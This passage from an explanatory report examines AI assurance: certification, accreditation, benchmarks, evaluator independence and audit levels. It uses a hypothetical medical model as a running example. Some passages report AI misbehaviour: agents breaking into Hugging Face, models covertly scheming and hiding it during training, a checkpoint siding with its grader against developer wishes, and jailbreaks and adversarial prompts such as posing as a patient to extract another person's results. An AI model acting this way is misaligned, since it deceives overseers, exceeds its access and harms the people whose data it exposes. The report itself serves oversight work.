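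The draft also requires the audit team to understand the kind of AI involved, the law, and the client's line of business, though different members can supply different parts. For the medical model, the team would need people who know language models and health care. The certifier must carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The insurance covers damage caused by failures in the certification work, not product liability, so a patient harmed by a bad reply from the model may not be covered.

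Certifiers sold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about nineteen months before these rules came out. Accreditation bodies judged the early certifiers mostly against older, more general requirements, although Canada's used a draft of the new ones. The early certificates are not worthless, as Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of suppliers' AI claims, points out. But a certificate from June 2025 can remain valid until June 2028, so buyers who are shown an early one should ask whether the certifier has since moved to the new rules.

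### A certified developer with a failing model

Suppose the medical developer accepts dangerous errors in up to 2% of drafts because a physician reads every draft before it goes out. It tests version 3.1 on 1,000 English messages. Physicians find dangerous errors in 14 drafts, or 1.4%, and the head of safety approves the release. In March, an auditor finds the policy, risk assessment, test report and signature in order, and the company gets its certificate.

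In June the hospital's laboratory tests version 3.2 on 500 messages, half of them in Spanish. It finds 4 dangerous drafts among the English replies and 15 among the Spanish ones, an overall rate of 3.8%. The hospital's contract allows 1%, so the model fails.

Both results can be correct because the auditor compared the company's conduct with ISO/IEC 42001, while the laboratory compared the model's drafts with the hospital's limit. They also examined different versions at different times, but the results could still have differed if they hadn't. If the laboratory had tested version 3.1 in March, in English only, and found the same 1.4%, the model would still have met the developer's limit but not the hospital's.

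The certificate depends more on the developer's response than on the failure itself. If the developer records the laboratory's result, withdraws the Spanish feature and tests a correction, its management system is working as intended. The auditor has good reason to find a breach at the next surveillance audit if the developer doesn't act on the report, and the certifier may then suspend or withdraw the certificate.

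The audit may also have been wrong. If the developer sells mainly to clinics in south Texas and its impact assessment never mentioned Spanish speakers, a competent auditor should have noticed the omission in March. The failed test would then be evidence against the audit as well as the model. A certifier can fairly answer many complaints by saying that it certifies the process, not the product, but that answer would not excuse overlooking this omission.

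Writers on the standard largely agree about its limits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not "that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair". *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes leaving the auditor's finding unchanged and adding a separate technical diagnosis of the system, and it applies this approach to a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. A separate diagnosis seems better than expanding the management audit until it appears to cover everything.

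Companies selling AI are less careful. When Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, received its certificate in October 2026, it claimed that clients could now "entirely bypass" months of supplier checks, according to a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). A hospital that did so would skip the only test in the example that included messages in Spanish.

### Who checks the certifier

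Anyone can issue a certificate, so *accreditation* is meant to give buyers a reason to trust the firm that issued it. A certifier or laboratory checks the client, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in Ohio can rely on a certificate from a firm accredited in Britain.

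The main American accreditor for ISO/IEC 42001 is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which is part of the American National Standards Institute. Global Accreditation Cooperation, which replaced the International Accreditation Forum, has run the international accreditation agreements since 1 January 2026.

Different general standards apply to different kinds of checker, and accreditation for one kind of work does not carry over to another.

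| Work | Standard for the body doing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring the share of dangerous drafts |
| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | Auditing how the developer manages its AI |
| Certifying products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying that version 3.1 meets set criteria |
| Certifying people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Examining a would-be AI auditor |
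| Verifying or validating claims | ISO/IEC 17029 | Checking the claim that 98% of drafts contain no dangerous error |
| Accrediting any of these bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Checking the laboratory or certifier |

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists the new ISO/IEC 42006 among its documents for certifiers and refers applicants to its accreditation process for ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, its standard for certifying people, on 31 March 2026, and this edition is the first to deal with AI.

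ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for verifying claims, may be the closest match to what the VET AI Act calls external assurance, since the bill is largely about checking developers' claims. However, ISO/IEC 17029 and NIST define "verification" and "validation" differently. Under ISO/IEC 17029, verification concerns claims about what has already happened, such as last month's error rate, and validation concerns claims about future use. NIST uses verification to mean checking a system against its specification, and validation to mean checking it against its intended purpose. A contract that requires "validation" should specify which definition applies.

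Accreditation is optional, and certifiers without it can charge less. Jose Costa, whose firm MHM Advisory was the first that Canada accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, warns that nobody independent has checked the competence or impartiality of unaccredited certifiers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right. Even if every certifier were accredited and everyone in the chain did the job properly, the hospital could trust only that the developer met ISO/IEC 42001, because certification does not test the model.

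### Looking up a certificate, and counting them

It is hard for a buyer to confirm that a certifier has the right accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, announced in November 2025 that Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 entries in UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. The international database of certificates also does not let users list certificates by certifier.

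The hospital should ask the developer for the certificate number, the names of the certifier and its accreditor, and the date the certifier was accredited for this standard. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, because the developer may have excluded a control the hospital cares about.

The same gaps make it hard to say how many companies have a certificate. ISO does not publish an official total. NovelVista, a training company, repeats an estimate of about 350 organisations worldwide by mid-2026. In October, Aventra put the number at fewer than 400, but it had a reason to prefer a small number because the same press release described it as part of an "elite tier". Neither figure comes from a register.

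If these estimates are roughly right, ISO/IEC 42001 certification is still rare, with about one certificate for every 250 issued for ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard. According to Global STD (2025), ISO's survey for 2024 counted 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but did not include ISO/IEC 42001.

The holders include many of the companies whose models other businesses build on. CEPA, a think tank, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. The certificate therefore won't help a buyer much in choosing between the leading developers, although it may help in assessing a small, little-known supplier.

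### Standards for testing, and laboratories to apply them

ISO is also writing standards for testing AI systems, the ISO/IEC 42119 series. SGS, a company that sells testing, welcomed the series as "a new era" in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). The series is at an early stage. Part 2, an overview of testing, came out in November 2025. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached the final-draft stage by 6 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Both are "technical specifications", which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, rather than full international standards.

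Part 2 applies an existing series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. According to ISO (2025), testers use the risks of a system to identify suitable tests. That is sensible, but the hospital would learn little from a statement that a laboratory "followed ISO/IEC 42119-2" unless the laboratory also listed the risks it had considered. If Spanish was not on the list, the laboratory may not have tested the system in Spanish.

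Part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified), simulation and evaluation. It includes how the AI parts of a system interact with the other parts, so it would cover a filter that blocks replies recommending a drug dose. NIST's draft standard on documentation, by contrast, would let the developer leave such a filter undocumented.

A testing standard has limited use unless laboratories can apply it consistently. NIST has accredited laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) for decades. According to NIST, a laboratory seeking accreditation must apply, pay a fee, host a visit from assessors, and correct any faults they find. It must also take part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories typically measure the same thing and compare their results. For AI, NVLAP might give five laboratories the same model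 and the same thousand messages to see whether they report similar error rates. If the rates ranged from 1% to 6%, accreditation would be premature.

NVLAP does not appear to offer accreditation for testing AI, but it could add a programme. NIST's *Establishment of a Laboratory Accreditation Program for Laboratories Performing System Integration Testing* (2021) announced one for laboratories that test federal warfare systems. Under NIST's *Part 285 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations*, a laboratory may use the NVLAP logo only on reports of testing within the scope of its accreditation, so a laboratory accredited to test encryption software could not put the logo on its report about the medical model.

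A suitable accreditation would show that a laboratory could do the test properly, but not that it was independent of the developer, because NVLAP accepts manufacturers' own laboratories. The hospital would still have to ask who owned the laboratory.

NIST began testing some models itself in July 2026, under a programme called AI Technology Evaluation. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on unseen data. The first three tasks involve analysing images. The programme should produce trustworthy scores on those tasks, but it does not accredit anyone and does not yet cover tasks such as drafting letters to patients.

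### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Private organisations have moved faster. AIUC-1 is an industry specification for AI agents, such as a medical model that a hospital allows to send replies and book appointments by itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, owns the specification, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

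AIUC-1 has 51 requirements covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with meeting them, says there are 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. It also says that auditors review a company's controls once a year and that technical testing takes place at least every quarter.

The audit examines the product much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally approved to carry out these audits, the auditor must look at the code, settings and logs of the agent in use. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, written to make it misbehave, before it can be certified. At the hospital, one such prompt might be a message from someone posing as a patient, telling the agent to forward another person's test results.

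Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1, calls it the most technically grounded certification available for agents. That may well be true, but the vendor decides which agent to submit, so a company with five agents could certify the safest one and put the badge on its home page. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the agent they are buying, with the same tools and data access.

AIUC-1's owner revises the standard every quarter, which largely addresses the complaint that standards can't keep up with AI. But this also means that two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements.

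AIUC-1 also has less independent oversight than ISO/IEC 42001. The company that owns AIUC-1 accredits the auditors and carries out the technical testing itself, whereas an outside body such as ANAB accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The company has a reason to be strict because it insures AI agents and may have to pay when one causes damage. But it also wants its certificate to be widely adopted, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and no outside body is responsible for checking which incentive has more influence.

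The certification is aimed mainly at large companies that buy AI agents. Sensiba reports that more than 250 security chiefs and other security leaders at large companies back the specification. Their support suggests demand, though it does not show how many of them refuse to buy an agent without the certificate. BSI now also sells the certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and this may attract customers who would not have trusted a start-up.

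### AILuminate, a graded benchmark

AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots instead of certifying them. It measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a hazardous request. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official prompts private reduces the risk that they end up in a chatbot's training data.

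A group of other AI models identifies the answers that break the benchmark's rules. The chatbot then receives a grade for each type of hazard and one overall, on a scale of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent. According to MLCommons, the grades depend on the share of answers that break the rules, generally compared with the results of two existing reference models. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 120 of 12,000 answers, a rate of 1%, will score well if the reference models' rate is 2% and badly if it is 0.2%.

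"Good" therefore means about as safe as other models within the range of the test, which may not be safe enough for a hospital. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk, that the results carry substantial uncertainty, and that the benchmark uses single artificial prompts instead of long conversations. The test would not cover a person who gradually talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice over twenty messages.

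The official results are public, so buyers and researchers can use them without paying for a test or asking the developer's permission. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), draws on them. It notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but that every model tested became less safe when researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark that measures how far a model's results fall under jailbreaks.

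The hospital could reasonably use AILuminate to drop a chatbot with a "Poor" grade from its list. But the benchmark covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi still in development, so the hospital could not use it to approve the medical model for its Spanish-speaking patients.

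## What makes an evaluator's finding credible

A hospital reading an outside report on the medical model wants to know whether the evaluator had a reason to favor the developer, whether it had the skills for the job, and how much access the developer gave it. A weakness in any one of these can make the report unreliable. An honest evaluator may miss the dangerous drafts because it lacks the right skills, and even if it has them, it may never get to test the version on sale.

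### The VET AI Act's test of independence

The VET AI Act, which U.S. Congress has yet to pass, lets only a "nonaffiliated third party" provide external assurance. The evaluator must meet four conditions:

- No common ownership: it shares no owner or corporate parent with the developer or deployer.
- Financial independence: it can demonstrate that it is financially independent of them.
- No shared employees: nobody on its staff also works for the developer or deployer.
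- Expertise: it is qualified to evaluate the type of system in question.

Ownership is fairly easy to check. The rule on employees is stricter than it looks. A laboratory fails the test if even one physician it employs part-time to grade the medical model's drafts also works at the hospital that will use the model. The laboratory could probably avoid the rule by hiring the same physician as a contractor, although the physician's ties to both organizations would be essentially the same.

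Financial independence is harder to judge because the bill doesn't define it. On a strict reading, the laboratory would lose its independence if it took any fee from the developer or from the hospital, which is the deployer. Only charities, governments or some common fund could then pay for external assurance. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, because the bill also orders a study of the market demand for assurance.

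### Four evaluators with ties to a developer

An evaluator that the developer pays for a single test would probably count as independent, as long as the fee is a small part of its income. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They suspect that this threshold may be too low for AI, because there are so few frontier developers (the companies with the most capable general-purpose models) to work for. Their cost estimates support this suspicion, since they expect an audit lasting several months to cost $1 million or more. At $1 million, an evaluator would need about $6.7 million in annual revenue to keep one such client under 15%, and $10 million to keep it under 10%.

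Even a small fee can influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract, but the contract's terms can at least stop a developer from paying for a particular answer. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment in which the applicant's fee doesn't depend on the findings, and the assessors set the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any of the system's answers. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. A hospital could reasonably accept a report produced on those terms, even though the developer paid for it.

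Free access to a model is a milder tie. Donors fund METR, but several large developers have also given it access to their models and free tokens (credit for running them), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use of the model under test is hardly a gift, because the test requires it. Free credit for other projects is closer to a donation, and an evaluator should probably disclose its value. METR would likely pass the bill's test, but a developer could still refuse it access next time, and the bill does not address that dependence.

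Suppose an accounting firm with $20 billion in revenue charges the developer $500,000 for an audit and $20 million for advice. This firm has the most obvious conflict of interest of the four evaluators. Most of the account partner's bonus may depend on the developer, and the firm may have to judge procedures that its own consultants recommended. Yet it might pass the bill's test most comfortably, because the developer supplies only about 0.1% of its revenue, far below any likely threshold. The bill also contains no rule against selling advice, whereas the draft rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid them to advise the clients they certify.

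On a literal reading, a nonprofit that depends on gifts from the developer's employees would also pass, because the money comes from individuals and the bill's independence criterion covers only the company. But employees often own shares, which could fall if a bad report delayed a release. A careful reader would worry less about a hundred engineers giving $1,000 each than about one executive giving $2 million. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that promotes the auditing of frontier developers, refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

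Former employees raise a similar problem. The bill's rule on shared staff no longer applies once an engineer leaves the developer for the evaluator, even if the engineer keeps a large shareholding in the developer. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the company they audit, and would require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also favour waiting periods for people moving in either direction. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, formerly led policy research at OpenAI.

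### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

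The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, so auditors no longer competed for the work. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

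Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

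The same auditors often worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the result doesn't depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluators have the same incentive to please clients as pollution auditors, since finding too many faults may lose them the next contract. The remedies are harder to transfer. Another engineer can check whether a chimney reading is correct, but two competent physicians may disagree about whether a draft is dangerous. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that exceeded the limits, while no American regulator has comparable powers over AI models in general. This matters especially for the second result, because a truthful report may not improve a product if nobody acts on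 it.

Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. If only a handful of laboratories can test whether a model would help make a biological weapon, a lottery among all AI evaluators might pick one that specialises in fraud risks. A separate draw for each specialism would avoid this, if each had enough evaluators. Developers would also have to share secrets with evaluators they hadn't chosen, so someone would need to vet them beforehand.

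Paying evaluators from a central fund has some support in AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, would help to start. The fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but it wouldn't make them independent of the industry unless someone other than the developers controlled the grants. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Whoever selected the evaluators under such a rule would need to be independent of the companies.

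Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy, because they could work even while developers still choose and pay their evaluators. Suppose a laboratory tests the medical model on 250 messages and reports no dangerous drafts. A second laboratory could retest 50 of those messages, using the same model version and definition of danger. If it found six dangerous drafts, the hospital would have good reason to ask what the first laboratory had done. The developer would have to keep the old version available, which is a modest requirement.

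### Who has the skills

Accounting firms know how to sample records, document their work and keep client information confidential. Those skills would help them determine whether a developer followed its own release policy, but would be much less useful for determining whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxin.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that conventional software auditors expect to read the code, while AI evaluators often can't see how a model reaches its answers. Evaluators therefore have to design experiments and interpret uncertain results, which is closer to laboratory science than to bookkeeping.

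Specialist laboratories already evaluate AI models. SecureBio, for example, has tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before release for skills relevant to biological weapons. These laboratories are better placed than accounting firms to judge what a model can do, but they may have little experience of examining a whole company, including its committees, access controls and years of internal records.

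Brundage and colleagues therefore expect large audits to combine organisations, with a lead auditor taking responsibility for the whole audit and subcontractors supplying particular skills. A laboratory should lead when the claim being audited concerns the model's behaviour, and an accounting firm could lead when the claim concerns the company's procedures. Otherwise, a well-known firm might put its name on technical work that it couldn't assess. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

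Nobody seems to have a good count of qualified AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, so few can have practised with deeper access. They want regular public figures on how many qualified auditors there are, and an accreditation programme that would certify specialities such as biosecurity. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. Demand will rise in 2028, when Illinois begins requiring audits.

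The people with the most relevant experience often hold shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under somebody else's direction. Legal risk may reduce the number of auditors further. An evaluator paid $500,000 for an audit could be sued for much more if its report damaged the developer's business, so it might decline to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, but warn against leaving nobody liable when a system causes harm.

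Europe hasn't settled what qualifications evaluators need either. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts what independence and qualifications outside evaluators of the most capable models should have.

A buyer can still look for evidence of competence instead of relying on an evaluator's reputation. One measure that Brundage and colleagues propose is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A hospital group could try a simple version by giving two laboratories the same 100 drafts, including twenty in which its own physicians had planted errors. Finding only eleven of the twenty would be evidence against a laboratory's expertise, whatever its size.

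### AEF-1

Several evaluation organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have set minimum conditions for their own work in a 2025 standard, AEF-1. The standard covers the terms on which an evaluator works and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluators working in the public interest. Speakers at its launch came from METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, among others.

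SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, explains how it meets the standard under five headings:

- Access and resources: SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one for release, and for another without safeguards. Its public report says so if the access was insufficient.
- Conflicts of interest: it discloses whether the developer paid, and accepts no payment that depends on the results.
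- Autonomy: it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public report.
- Methods and results: it reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions, and for how long it had access.
- Sensitive information: the developer can identify trade secrets for removal but can't remove unfavourable findings.

These terms help readers as well as evaluators. A hospital that receives a report on the medical model can check whether the report names the version, states who paid for the evaluation and describes any limits on access. If any of these are missing, the hospital can ask for them without knowing anything about machine learning.

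SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with the model's scores on tasks SecureBio has shared. If a model scored 90% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, its developer might have trained it on the shared ones. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when this is safe, which makes it harder for the developer to quote one favourable sentence and omit the rest.

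An evaluator could satisfy every condition in AEF-1 and still use a poor test. A developer can still choose and pay a lenient evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, a safeguard that Brundage and colleagues consider insufficient by itself. The evaluators who wrote AEF-1 will also apply it to themselves. AEF-1 is best classed as an industry specification, so following it would probably not be enough to make a test count as external assurance under the VET AI Act.

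### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much an evaluator can conclude from the access it had. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send a model questions and read the answers. *White-box* access includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Grey-box* access falls between the two. A company can also choose which records and staff to make available, just as it can with its models.

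Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit was. The last column below paraphrases their examples of what an auditor might conclude.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | One system and the decisions about it | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." |
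| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, test logs, safety documents, incident records and interviews across departments | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this product." |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and any process or decision | The whole company | "The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size." |
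| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The whole company, even if it is trying to deceive the auditors | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them." |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 at least $1 million. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could each cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

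Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators or for groups that promote auditing, so they have an interest in persuading companies to buy more audits. But the levels also limit what auditors can claim. An auditor that has spent three weeks with one model can't use an AAL-1 report to vouch for the whole company, though the developer's marketing department might welcome that overstatement.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

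Accountants already grade their confidence, usually in two levels. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the accountant does less work, relying heavily on questions to managers and checks of whether the figures look plausible. The accountant then states the conclusion in negative form, for example that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. *Reasonable assurance* means high confidence, though not certainty. It requires more evidence, including direct tests of records and controls, and supports a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects.

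AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in the amount of work and the negative wording of the conclusion. "We found no evidence" accurately summarizes three weeks' testing, but a hurried reader may take it to mean "there is no danger". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

AAL-2 is closer to reasonable assurance because the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can make positive statements. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them, while a financial auditor has to plan for material fraud as well as honest error. An investor who took "moderate assurance" to mean "reasonable assurance" would therefore expect too much. AAL-3 addresses most concealment, but it costs far more and requires much deeper access than reasonable assurance normally does.

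Accountants' terms describe confidence in a conclusion, whatever its subject, while the AALs combine confidence with scope, so the auditor examines more of the company at each level. This makes the AALs easy to remember but less flexible. For example, no AAL quite fits a hospital that might want very high confidence about one medical model and have no interest in the developer's other products.

### One claim at two levels

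Suppose a frontier developer announces, "Our safeguards block weapons assistance." An auditor first has to make the claim testable. The developer might agree to limit it to biological weapons and define assistance as anything that would help a novice more than an ordinary internet search.

At AAL-1, a small team spends three weeks sending the model 600 requests. It starts with the safeguards off, because blocking a request that the model couldn't help with anyway doesn't show that the safeguards work. The model gives useful help on 240 requests. The team repeats those 240 with the safeguards on, and none succeeds. If the requests are a fair sample, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of similar requests would get past the safeguards.

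Even at a success rate of 1.2%, a persistent attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker would also learn from each failure, so testing with a fixed list of requests gives little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against the most determined people. The AAL-1 auditor could fairly write, "In three weeks of testing version 4 through its API, we found no request that defeated the safeguards." The auditor would have to take the company's word for whether the same safeguards protect the company's other products.

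At AAL-2, the auditor spends several months on the same claim. It reruns some of the developer's tests and brings in specialists who adapt their attacks as they go. It checks that the model it tested matches the one customers use. It also reads records of past incidents and interviews the staff who can grant exceptions.

Suppose the AAL-2 auditor finds that 3 of the developer's 40 largest customers have a version with the safeguards turned off for research. The AAL-1 finding about version 4 would still be true, but the developer's announcement would be false. The auditor could report that the safeguards were active on the public product, that the developer had run its tests as described, and that three customers had an exemption. The developer could then correct the announcement or withdraw the exemptions.

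Even then, the auditor couldn't rule out a version the company had deliberately hidden, or a customer it hadn't sampled. It also couldn't promise that the safeguards would stop attacks invented later.

### What the developer keeps outside the scope

More time and access don't help an evaluator answer a question that the developer has excluded from the scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's inquiry into the incident. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior had arisen in training and how to address it. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that behaved this way.

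Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), wants outsiders to examine the training process. Evaluators usually test only the finished model. Apollo argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release, either because the model has learned to hide them or because the developer has trained away the visible symptoms. An assessor could look for these signs in *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warnings.

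Some evidence suggests that checkpoints can differ a great deal. MINT Research describes Apollo's tests on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The tests show that training can change such behavior quickly, but not that the behavior disappears before release, which is the more worrying part of Apollo's argument. Apollo also intends to conduct these assessments itself, so it has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in them.

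### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons for limiting access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a rival could learn from its training methods. An evaluator with several clients might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), produced by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, matches kinds of access with the security risks they create. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, test them by independent methods and supply missing expertise. It supports such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers wide discretion to decline them.

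Evaluators also keep some material secret, because test questions lose their value once a developer has seen them, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish.

Most of the protections that Brundage and colleagues propose are already used in company mergers and security testing. Auditors can work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. The lead auditor can split the work so that few people see everything. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Without a rule like this, a developer with a serious problem could do better by withholding its records than by sharing them.

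A newer method tries to hide each side's secrets from the other. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August, AVERI tested a small Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google didn't see the questions. MINT Research explains how it worked:

1. Each side submitted its code, and both had to approve the whole program before it could run.
2. The hardware produced a signed record of the code it was running, so that neither side could substitute something else.
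3. The questions and the model's weights entered a sealed area of a Google computer in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The pilot fell short of the full design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. Google's services also signed the hardware's record, so AVERI still had to trust Google for that step. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fitted on a single chip, and the engineers have not yet done this with a model that needs many. The chipmaker measured the computing overhead at under 5%. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, which standard contracts could reduce.

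This arrangement suits benchmark tests, where one side has questions and the other has a model. It wouldn't help an auditor who needs to interview staff or find out which customers have an exemption. It also doesn't settle who gets to read the result. AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score for the model.

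## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A company can ignore a voluntary standard until someone it depends on makes compliance a condition of something it needs, such as permission to sell a product, a large contract or insurance. This can happen without any change to the standard's text. American regulators, buyers, courts and insurers have used the methods below for decades, mostly for physical goods, but they could use them for AI too.

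| Route | Who makes the standard matter | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A legislature or regulator | A penalty for breaking the law |
| Recognition | A regulator that approves products | Slower approval, with more evidence to supply |
| Deferral | A regulator that could write its own rule | A mandatory rule, if too few companies comply |
| Purchasing | A buyer | Losing the contract |
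| Negligence | A court, after someone is hurt | Damages |
| Insurance | An insurer | A higher premium, or no cover |

### Regulators

A regulator can make a voluntary standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means citing the standard in a rule instead of reprinting it. The cited text then has the force of law. For example, ASTM International, a standards body, had a voluntary standard for about two decades to keep dressers from tipping over onto children, but companies could legally sell dressers that failed it. In December 2022, after a campaign by parents whose children had died, Congress passed the STURDY Act. The act required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt a voluntary standard as law if the standard met certain conditions, such as including a test that simulates the weight of a child of up to 60 pounds. ASTM revised its standard, and the commission made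 it mandatory for dressers manufactured from 1 September 2023.

A state could cite ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, in the same way. But the law would then cover policies and records, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no test comparable to the one based on a 60-pound child.

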